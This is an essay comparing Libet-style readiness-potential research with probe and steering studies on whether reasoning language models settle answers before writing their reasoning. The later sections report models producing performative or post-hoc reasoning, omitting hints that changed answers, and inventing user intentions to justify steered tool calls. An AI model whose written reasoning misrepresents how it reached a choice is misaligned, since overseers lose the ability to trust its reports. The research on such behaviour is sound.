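In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) studied five college students. Each student watched a spot of light circle a dial like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. She waited for one full turn and then, whenever she felt like it, flicked the fingers or wrist of her right hand. The researchers encouraged her to let the urge to move "appear on its own", without planning when to act. A few seconds later, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

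Electrodes on the participant's scalp recorded the readiness potential, and electrodes on her forearm showed when the muscle became active. A single movement did not yield a meaningful readiness potential, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements, lined up at the moment the muscle became active.

When students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students timed their wish to move at about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, or about 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. When they had planned some of the movements, the readiness potential began about a second before the muscle became active.

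Libet and colleagues also checked how well the students could time an experience. When the students felt a weak pulse on the hand at an unpredictable moment, they reported it about 50 milliseconds too early on average. If their reports of wanting to move were early by the same amount, the wish would have come about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the gap would be larger. The students also timed their movements about 85 milliseconds earlier than the muscle became active, which suggests that such reports are not very accurate.

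Libet's inference had three steps:

1. The readiness potential shows that the brain has begun to initiate a movement.
2. It starts several hundred milliseconds before the person is aware of wanting to move.
3. So the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to perform it.

Others have gone further and concluded that the brain makes the decision and the person only finds out about it. Libet didn't think the movement was inevitable once the build-up had begun. He suggested that someone who becomes aware of an urge still has time to veto it, so consciousness could stop an act it had not started.

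### Urges and decisions

The gap itself has held up fairly well. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, review an analysis of almost 40 experiments like Libet's. Six of them measured the time between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention, which averaged 479 milliseconds.

People's reports of when they intended to act are less trustworthy. In one experiment that Triggiani and colleagues describe, people pressed a button that had no click they could feel, and a beep signalled each press. The researchers secretly delayed the beep by 5 to 60 milliseconds. The later the beep came, the later people said their intention to press had occurred. A beep after the press can't change when someone decided to press, so people must work out the time of their intention partly from what happens afterwards. In another study,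 highly hypnotisable people reported that their intention came about 20 milliseconds after they moved.

Errors of this size are too small to explain a gap of several hundred milliseconds. But they make it doubtful that the reports show when a conscious intention begins, and Triggiani and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to find that moment.

The philosopher Alfred Mele, one of this group, objects that Libet's participants were not timing a decision. Libet and colleagues described the experience to them as an urge, an intention or a decision, and the participants usually settled on "wanting" or "urge". Mele thinks these words refer to different things. A man may want to go to a party in San Diego and also want to go to one in San Francisco on the same night. He forms an intention, which settles what he will do, only when he decides between them. A woman in a meeting may feel an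 urge to check her phone but decide to leave it in her bag.

If Mele is right, the early part of the readiness potential may reflect whatever produces an urge to move, and the decision to act on that urge may come later. Early brain activity therefore doesn't establish that the decision was made early. Mele's argument doesn't show that people consciously start their movements, since even the urge reaches awareness well after the readiness potential begins.

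Brain activity can also precede something that is clearly an intention. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 people formed an intention to press a key, then waited for one turn of the clock before pressing it. On average, they reported forming the intention 2,558 milliseconds before the press. A distinctive pattern of brain activity began 382 milliseconds before the reported intention. But forming an intention presumably takes time, so the activity could be part of that process rather than a sign that it had already finished.

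### Predicting a choice and cancelling a movement

Libet's participants chose when to move but not what to do. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues gave people a choice of moving their left or right hand and scanned their brains with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. The participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second and later said which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They reported deciding about one second before they moved. According to Triggiani and colleagues, activity in two brain regions indicated about seven seconds ahead which hand people would use. Blood flow responds slowly, so the brain activity itself may have occurred up to ten seconds ahead.

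The predictions were only slightly better than chance, which is 50% when there are two hands, so this result is less dramatic than it first seems beside Libet's half second. Suppose someone who has used her left hand three times in a row is a little more likely to use her right hand next. A scanner that detected this tendency could predict her choice better than chance before she had decided anything. The low accuracy doesn't prove that this happened, because a scanner might also give an imprecise reading of a decision the brain has already made. But a small early bias would explain the result just as well, and it would leave the choice mostly undecided.

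In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still stop once the build-up has begun. A computer analysed people's brain activity as they prepared to move and could show them a stop signal. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that people could cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the signal came at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If the signal came after this "point of no return", they moved anyway. *Probing for Intentions* cites a study by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who put the point at about 130 milliseconds.

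The start of the readiness potential therefore does not commit a person to moving. It could still reflect a decision, because people can reverse their decisions. For example, someone who gets up to leave a party might sit down again because a friend has arrived.

The result raises a problem for Libet's veto. If people become aware of an urge only 150 to 200 milliseconds before they move, they may have little or no time left to stop. However, the participants needed time to see and respond to the stop signal. Someone who changes her mind without a signal might be able to stop later than the participants could, although changing her mind would also take time.

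### How random fluctuations can look like an early decision

*An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) questions whether the build-up reflects a decision. Libet's participants had agreed to move at some point but had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Schurger and colleagues suggest that this gave them a weak general push towards moving, and that random fluctuations in brain activity determined exactly when they moved.

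Their model is a leaky accumulator, which is a running total that collects input and steadily loses part of what it has collected. If we count time in equal steps, the total changes at each step by

Δx = I − kx + cξ

Here x is the current total and Δx is the change in it. I is a constant push. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) calls it the imperative because it represents the demand to move sooner or later. The constant k is the share of the total that leaks away at each step. The term ξ is noise, a new random number at each step that is as likely to be negative as positive, and c sets its strength. In this model, the decision is the moment x reaches a threshold, when the brain sends the command to move.

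Suppose I is 2, k is 0.2 and the threshold is 15. Without noise, the total would settle at 10, where the push and the leak cancel out (0.2 × 10 = 2). If the total is 13 and the noise adds 1.6, the new total is 13 + 2 − 2.6 + 1.6 = 14. The table shows the last few steps of four invented runs, lined up at the step where each reached the threshold.

| Steps before reaching the threshold | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
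|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 11 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Run B | 7 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Run C | 12 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Run D | 10 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10.75 | 11.5 | 13 | 15.5 |

The average climbs smoothly from 10 to 15.5, although every run falls at least once. Nothing was settled in any run three or four steps before the end, though the average alone might suggest that preparation began then. Run C reached 13 four steps before the end and fell back to 10. Two steps before the end it was at 13 again, and this time it reached the threshold only because of the noise that followed.

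The ramp comes from how we chose the data. Each total consists mostly of what remained from the previous step, so a total that has just reached the threshold was probably already fairly high one step earlier, and a little lower the step before that. Further back, it was no higher on average than at any other time. Researchers who line up their recordings at the moment of movement make the same selection, because they leave out all the times when the activity rose and fell again without a movement.

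If this is right, the readiness potential can begin half a second or more before a movement even though the decision comes much later. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports the model's estimate that the decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to when people say they first wanted to move, so most of Libet's gap disappears.

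Schurger and colleagues also tested the model's prediction that people would respond faster to a signal if the running total happened to be high already, because it would have less far to rise. They interrupted people at unpredictable times with a sound, and people had to press a button as soon as they heard it. As expected, the fast responses followed a slow build-up that had started well before the sound.

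### Indirect evidence for the model

Bogler and colleagues point out that the evidence for the role of these fluctuations is "only indirect". Schurger and colleagues inferred the fluctuations from a model that fits both the readiness potential averaged over many trials and how long people waited before moving. Nobody has measured them in a single trial and watched them reach a threshold.

A rival model fits both about as well. In this model, the total starts each trial at a random level and climbs in a straight line, at a speed also set at random, until it reaches the threshold. There is no noise during the wait, so the time of the movement is fixed from the beginning. This model also predicts faster responses to the sound when the build-up is further along. Bogler and colleagues don't claim that it is correct, but they say the debate between early and late decisions is still open.

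They also think that other researchers have exaggerated the role of noise. When they ran the 2012 model 10,000 times, the constant push contributed far more than the noise to the total input before a movement. The ups and downs of the noise cancelled out on average. They compare this to a strong person leaning on a door that opens only when a weak person rattles it slightly. Both are necessary, but the strong person supplies most of the force. However, the noise accounts for all the differences in timing from one trial to the next, and timing was the only thing Libet's participants had to choose.

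Haynes and his co-authors say they are not trying to restore the readiness potential to its old place in the debate about free will, though he also worked on the brain scans that Soon and colleagues reported and might have welcomed a defence of early decisions. A movement time fixed at the start of a trial wouldn't have to be an unconscious decision. Someone who has just moved twice in quick succession might think she should wait longer this time to avoid seeming predictable.

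Libet's argument assumes that the act begins when the build-up begins. We would expect the curve he measured if that were true, but we would also expect it if random fluctuations settled the timing at the last moment. The argument therefore fails as it stands, even though nobody has shown that the accumulator model is true.

### Choices that matter

A person flicking her wrist has no considerations to weigh. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the readiness potential also precedes choices between real alternatives in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which charity should receive $1,000, and a lottery decided which choices the researchers would honour. In the other blocks, each charity would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Participants saw the same kind of display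 and pressed the same keys in both cases.

| | Choice affected the donation | Choice made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Agreement with the participant's earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Participants with a clear build-up in the last second | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

A typical readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the choices that mattered. Maoz and colleagues had expected this from the accumulator model, because a choice people care about should depend on how much they value each charity rather than on random noise.

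Participants took more than twice as long over meaningful choices as over arbitrary ones, which might have blurred the readiness potential before the meaningful choices. To check this, Maoz and colleagues compared the people who were quickest at the meaningful choices with those who were slowest at the arbitrary ones, and the difference in readiness potential remained. Their evidence that meaningful choices produced no readiness potential at all is weaker. Their original analysis of its size was inconclusive. When they instead used a period just before the movement as the baseline, the data were about three times as likely if there was no readiness potential as if there was one. A separate analysis of its slope, which doesn't depend on a baseline, also favoured its absence.

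Later work has made this harder to interpret. *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), which Maoz co-authored, found the opposite. Fifty people squeezed a handgrip to choose between two options that filled virtual buckets with paint. Full buckets earned them money in some blocks and nothing in others. The readiness potential was stronger when money was at stake, although the statistical support for this was modest.

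Pech and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. Their participants had to wait at least a second before responding, the handgrip recorded movements less precisely than a key, and people were earning money for themselves rather than for charity. Three other studies had found no significant difference between meaningful and arbitrary choices. One compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump, but it had only two participants. Pech and colleagues warn that these studies may have been too small to detect a difference.

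Some of their participants also rated how much they had deliberated, from 0 to 100. The typical rating was 21 when no money was at stake, 66 when they had to compare the options in one respect, and 87 when they had to compare them in two. Yet the size of the readiness potential was about the same for the easier and harder comparisons, so it doesn't seem to vary with how much someone deliberates. Its presence or absence before a choice is therefore poor evidence of whether the person deliberated.

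### Watching a choice form

Other brain signals may be more informative. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes during voluntary decisions* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), 49 adults saw a series of balloons. Some balloons had two colours, and participants chose one. Others had only one colour, which they had to take. Participants pressed the same key whichever colour they took, as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards, so preparing to press could not reveal their choice.

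Fong and colleagues looked at a signal over the back of the head that researchers use to track how a decision develops when people judge what they see. Before both free and forced choices, the signal rose faster when people decided quickly, and it reached about the same level just before they pressed the key, however long the decision took. We would expect this if people gather support for an option until they have enough to choose it. The readiness potential over the left side of the brain also reached a fairly constant level, but the evidence that it rose faster for faster decisions was less reliable. Fong and colleagues think it acts more like a late gate for the movement than a record of the developing choice.

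This is some evidence that free choices take shape gradually after people see the options, though few people have strong reasons to prefer a pink balloon to an orange one. The signals also looked much the same whether people had two colours to choose from or only one, so they can't show that anyone compared the two. And people had to identify the colours before responding, which may account for part of the build-up.

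### What an early signal would have to predict

An early brain signal is evidence of an early decision only if it helps predict which option the person will choose. If the same activity precedes both left-hand and right-hand choices, it can't be the decision to use the left hand. It might reflect attention, expectation, or the need to act soon.

*From intention to action*, Jeay-Bizot's (2026) dissertation at Chapman University, argues that researchers who study voluntary action have neglected this requirement. He trained software to distinguish brain activity before voluntary decisions from activity in a closely matched control condition, and the software did this well only very close to the movement. Earlier studies seemed to succeed much further ahead of the movement because they compared the activity before it with an earlier stretch of the same recording. Brain activity drifts slowly,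 so two stretches can differ even if no decision was made between them.

In another of his studies, the early signals before choices that felt spontaneous did not indicate which option people would choose. He concludes that researchers have not yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them. Schurger and Maoz supervised the dissertation, so it is not independent support for their side of the debate. The brain scans by Soon and colleagues partly meet his requirement, since they indicated which hand people would use, but only slightly better than chance and for a choice that people had no reason to make either way.

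Even a signal that accurately predicted a deliberate choice would not rule out that deliberation produced it. Suppose a woman spends a week comparing two job offers and realises on Friday evening that she will take the one closer to home. If a scanner could have predicted this on Friday afternoon, she became aware of her decision some hours after her brain reached it, but the week of comparing salaries and commutes could still have produced it. Deliberation, as defined here, doesn't require her to be aware of every step, and we should expect any comparison in the brain to leave some trace before she knows the result.

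The prediction would count against deliberation if it could be made before she had considered the offers, and if nothing she learned about them afterwards could change the outcome. None of these experiments has shown that for a choice that matters. The charity experiment suggests the opposite, because when the choice mattered, people usually chose the charity they had rated higher and took about 0.4 seconds longer if their two ratings were close. They took almost exactly as long over close pairs as over others when the choice made no difference. We would expect this if they compared the charities only when they had a reason to.

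## Whether reasoning models decide before they reason

Researchers can check more directly in a language model than in a brain whether an early signal predicts the choice itself, because they can record every internal activation, change some of them, and rerun the same question.

### Reading a decision and pushing it

To look for a decision, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations at one layer and one position in the text and returns a probability. Esakkiraja and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a weather service, and used the standard form

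ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. The researchers set the weights using runs where they know what the model did, then test the probe on other runs.

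The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a random run that ended in a tool call than to a random run that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three runs with a tool call, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two runs without one. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that the probe ranks 95% of such pairs correctly, not that it gets 95% of decisions right.

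A probe may also read something that accompanies a choice without affecting it. To test for an effect, researchers use activation steering. They average the activations over runs with a tool call (μ<sub>+</sub>) and runs without one (μ<sub>−</sub>), and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations h:

v = μ<sub>+</sub> − μ<sub>−</sub>

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the model away from calling a tool. If pushing along v changes the model's choice much more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, then v affects the choice.

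### What a probe can read before the first written word

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Some requests called for a tool, while others came with no suitable tool or left out necessary details. Just before the models wrote their first word of reasoning, the best probes predicted the tool decision with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.9 in the fourth. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it recovered to nearly 1 by the end.

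*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports early answers in five ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. For anachronisms, the AUROC for predicting the answer before any reasoning was at least 0.988 in every model. For puzzles about the order of objects on a shelf, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning helped most on these puzzles, where the answer was hardest to predict in advance, and raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

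When Cox and colleagues turned to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, their probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found little evidence of an early decision when a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe on its activations predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little predictive information.

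This comparison also matters for the tool experiment. Some requests there could come with an empty list of tools, which would make it easy to predict that the model wouldn't call one. A probe with an AUROC above 0.9 may have detected a decision or features of the request that make the decision easy to predict. A classifier given only the text would help show how much of the score comes from such features.

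### What 80% agreement leaves for reasoning to change

Esakkiraja and colleagues also compared the probe's reading before the reasoning with its reading at the end. The two agreed more than 80% of the time. The final reading almost always matched what the model did, so in up to 20% of runs the model made a different choice from the one the early reading indicated.

How many of these were changes of mind depends on how often the early probe misread the model. If e is the share of runs it misread and r is the share in which reasoning reversed the early choice, and the two are independent, then

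share of disagreements = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

With 20% disagreement, 100 runs would include 20 reversals if the probe never misread the model, about 12 if it misread 10 runs, and none if it misread 20. Agreement of 80% is also less impressive when there are only two options. In one of the test sets, calling a tool was the right response to about 57% of requests, so always predicting a tool call would have matched a perfectly accurate model about 57% of the time.

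The reasoning may still have mattered in the other 80 runs. Suppose a couple like a house as soon as they see it but pay for a survey before buying. The surveyor finds nothing wrong and they buy the house, as their first impression predicted. They would not have bought it if the surveyor had found subsidence. To learn whether a model's reasoning works like this, we have to change what the reasoning contains and see whether the answer changes.

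When Cox and colleagues replaced their chat models' reasoning with a row of dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes had been almost perfect, these edits changed between 52% and 78% of the answers. The models evidently had an answer before they wrote anything, but edited reasoning could still change it.

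The effect can be larger when models act on what they see. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write their reasoning before choosing an action. When they replaced this reasoning with an incorrect version but left the camera images unchanged, the navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Written reasoning can therefore determine an action, although models may seldom write anything so misleading themselves. The more capable models did better when trained to choose first and explain afterwards, so reasoning that affects a choice doesn't always improve it.

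### Pushing the early signal

Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test set. The table shows the results with the strongest steering, out of 100 runs in each case.

| Model and test set | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
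| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect isn't due to general disruption.

The models often wrote reasons for the choice the researchers had induced. In one run, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. On the When2Call requests, two other language models agreed on how to classify 58 of the runs in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented support for the call, such as an intention the user never expressed. In the other five, they judged that it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds.

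When steered away from a tool, the models more often produced hesitant reasoning. Qwen3-4B would normally run a search when given a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Under steering, its reasoning included doubts about whether it also needed the state, and it replied by requesting more information from the user.

These experiments show that the direction affects the choice, but not that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push both while the model read the request and while it wrote, so the push could affect every step of the reasoning. It also had a much larger effect on Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned first. On When2Call, the strongest push added a tool call in 62% of runs with reasoning and 29% without. If the decision had already been final, the reasoning shouldn't have made so much difference. The push may work partly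 by changing which considerations the model writes down, though a longer text also gives the push more steps to act on.

Cox and colleagues likewise kept steering the model until it had given its answer, and they accept that this may have biased the answer directly. Some of their models invented a false premise, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned correctly from it. Others stated the right premises and drew the wrong conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were, so the written reasoning can't have produced that answer. But when Cox and colleagues checked the classification of 200 steered answers, more than half had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, so steering often damaged the reasoning more generally.

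Steering GPT-OSS 20B changed hardly any more answers than an unrelated push did, even on anachronisms, where the early answer was easy to read. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out their answers largely while they write. The weak steering effect would be important evidence against early decisions, but the method may not suit this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture required a different technique.

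### When the answer settles

How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tracked each model's answer with a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and by asking another language model which answer the text so far indicated.

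On MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the other model could infer the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the other model's accuracy changed as the text grew. A large difference suggests that the text is performative, meaning the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it already holds with confidence. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two benchmarks differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

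In one case of performative reasoning, someone asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. People don't deliberate about facts they know either. A pupil could write a page of working to show that Paris is the capital of France if a teacher demanded it, and this wouldn't show that she never deliberates.

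In another case, the model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first leaned towards the Python 2 answer. When its reasoning reached the difference between the versions, both its text and the probe's reading changed. Across the MMLU answers, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often per step when the probe had not been highly confident throughout as when it had. A written "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but these remarks did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's reading, so they are poor evidence of when its answer changed.

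Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment at which the answer settles. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence p<sub>i</sub> after sentence i. The commitment boundary i\* is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i−1</sub>

i\* = the sentence with the largest Δ<sub>i</sub>

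If confidence after successive sentences were 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.90 and 0.93, the boundary would be the fourth sentence, because it raises confidence the most, by 0.78. In GPT-OSS 20B's answers to mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning, depending on the task, but often after only 13% to 23% of Gemma 4's. The final answer barely changed after the boundary, although the models continued to generate expressions of doubt and checks of their work.

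Scalena and colleagues left out problems that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and kept only those on which reasoning greatly raised its confidence. The study therefore can't show how often models decide before they start writing, but it does show that the text before the boundary matters on many problems. In a sizeable share of cases, the model first favoured another answer with some confidence and then abandoned it.

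They also altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning by up to five. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered half, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model still had its correct earlier working in its context when only the later numbers were wrong.

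Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effect on the answer. This seems too strong, since altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, though in some of these the altered number may have been the answer itself, which the model then copied. Later steps that check an answer can also matter even if they usually leave it unchanged. A bookkeeper who adds up a column twice usually gets the same total, but she would look for a mistake if the totals differed. Scalena and colleagues also say that the later text may have other uses, such as helping with follow-up questions.

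### A decision that appears late

In Mendi and Bent's experiment, a probe still had difficulty detecting the decision to speak three quarters of the way through the reasoning, when its AUROC was at most about 0.68. The AUROC reached 0.976 by the end, but this figure is less informative than it looks because the model may have written down its conclusion by then, and the probe could be reading that.

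The long flat stretch is better evidence, but the probe may have missed a decision that was already present. Mendi and Bent used linear probes on one position at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that such probes did little better than chance on their models, and they succeeded only with attention probes, which combine activations from the whole text so far. However, when Mendi and Bent trained the same model to answer without reasoning, a linear probe read its decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The method can therefore detect a decision at that position, at least in a model trained to produce one there.

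They also tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of decisions, while keeping the first half and cutting the rest changed 27.7%. The filler was a needed control because disturbing the format alone made this model speak much more often. The first half therefore kept some decisions in place, although the decision could not yet be decoded with a probe then. We would expect this if the model were collecting considerations before it chose.

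The effect was modest, and the early signal was somewhat stronger when Mendi and Bent used full conversations instead of three-line extracts. Their result shows that a reasoning model does not have to decide before it reasons, but it does not show that late decisions are typical.

### Reading the next word instead of the choice

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out another problem with probes. Suppose a model is working out who owns a dog and writes, "It could be Anna, but she is allergic, so it must be Ben." Just before it writes "Anna", its activations have to contain whatever it needs to produce that name, so a probe that finds "Anna" there hasn't found the model's decision.

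To separate the two, Han and colleagues trained one probe to identify M, the candidate the model was about to name, and another to identify F, its final answer. They tested both just before the model first named a wrong candidate, at a point where it hadn't yet mentioned the right one. With K candidates, guessing finds F once in K times. Since M is always wrong at these points, a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would find M once in K − 1 times. Subtracting these baselines gives the emission gap:

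gap = [accuracy for M − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for F − average of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B on a set of artificial reasoning problems, the gap was (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The probe nearly always predicted the next name correctly but could hardly predict the model's final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.575. Neither model was using a trained reasoning mode, and both wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to.

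When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activations, a probe could detect it at a tenth of its full strength, so the probes for F weren't simply too weak. But the model might represent its answer in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

The probe's accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote that answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. This resembles the ramp in averaged brain recordings, which may also be poor evidence of when the choice was settled. The causes differ, though. The probe's accuracy rises because a model has to represent a word before writing it, not because of random fluctuations. Han and colleagues could check for this effect by testing a different word, whereas Libet's participants made only one kind of movement.

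Han and colleagues also found a contrary case, in which a probe could often read a model's final answer before the model had mentioned any option. They tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and an attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used. At points where the next option the model would mention was not its final answer, the probe beat a simple baseline by 62.8 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23.0 points when predicting the next option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just solving the questions itself.

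Nobody knows why the results differ. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and types of probe, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't learn. The final answer is also probably easier for a probe to learn than the next option, because it stays the same throughout a run while the next option keeps changing.

The problem is worst for probes in the middle of reasoning. It can't easily explain what Esakkiraja and colleagues found when they probed before the first word of reasoning, because a model usually starts by restating the request, not by stating whether it will use a tool.

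### What happens while the model reads the question

In all of these studies, "before reasoning" means only before written reasoning, since the model has already processed the whole prompt. The version of Qwen3-8B that Mendi and Bent trained to answer directly did all its work during that processing. It still made better decisions about when to speak than the original model did with written reasoning, but this doesn't show that it compared speaking with staying silent.

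Before the original model began to reason, a probe could already identify what kind of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The kind of help became harder to read as the decision became easier to read. The model seems to have registered a relevant consideration before it made its choice, although the early signal may show only that it had understood the conversation.

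*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives an example of how easily we can mistake such a signal for a decision. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used another language model to interpret the activations just before the recommendation. The interpretation was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking, but also in 5 of 6 that ended in driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning sometimes overrides it. This is possible given so few runs, but a signal that comes before both answers can't be the decision to give one of them. The question alone may activate the concept of walking.

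A better test would change one relevant fact in the prompt and nothing else. In the "Baby Shark" case, researchers could add a tool that plays music and measure the early signal again before the model writes anything. If the signal switched to predicting a tool call only when the added tool could play the song, the model would already have taken account of what its tools can do. If it switched for any added tool, it would look much more like a habit.

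## Which requirements on deliberation survive the evidence

Anyone who argues that invented reasons or early signals rule out deliberation relies on some view of what deliberation requires. Six requirements have some appeal. We can test each by asking whether a person could fail it while clearly deliberating, like the patient who spends a week comparing two treatments. If she could, we have to either drop the requirement or deny that she deliberated, and only a radical sceptic would deny that she did.

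| Requirement | People | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports of one's reasons | Often fail when the real cause is one they wouldn't expect | Vary widely with the model and the test | Useful evidence, but not required |
| Noticing when someone replaces one's choice | Notice some swaps and mention fewer | Often succeed if they can reread the choice | Not required |
| No choice that others can predict before the reasoning | Fail | Fail on some tasks | Not required |
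| Awareness of deciding at the moment of decision | Doubtful | Unknown | Not required |
| Reasoning that can change the outcome | Succeed | Succeed in many tests, mostly of open models | Required |
| Holding to one's reasons and correcting them | Succeed in part | Succeed in part, within a conversation | Matters over many choices, not for a single one |

### Knowing one's reasons and one's choice

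An agent can deliberate without being able to say truthfully what decided its choice, though requiring this seems natural because the agent did the weighing. People often give false reasons sincerely, and reasoning models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer. Both failures are compatible with deliberation, because an agent can compare its options without being able to describe the comparison.

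We may expect more because we confuse two questions. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, separates what led an agent to a decision from what made the decision a good one. We commonly treat an answer to one as an answer to both, because we assume that people who justify a choice know what caused it. He describes software that explained a program's moves in the video game Frogger with reasons it had learned from human players. People preferred these explanations to more accurate ones, so an explanation that sounds like a deliberator's is weak evidence of deliberation. Accurate reports are better evidence. If a woman says in advance which facts would change her mind, and they then do, she has probably weighed them.

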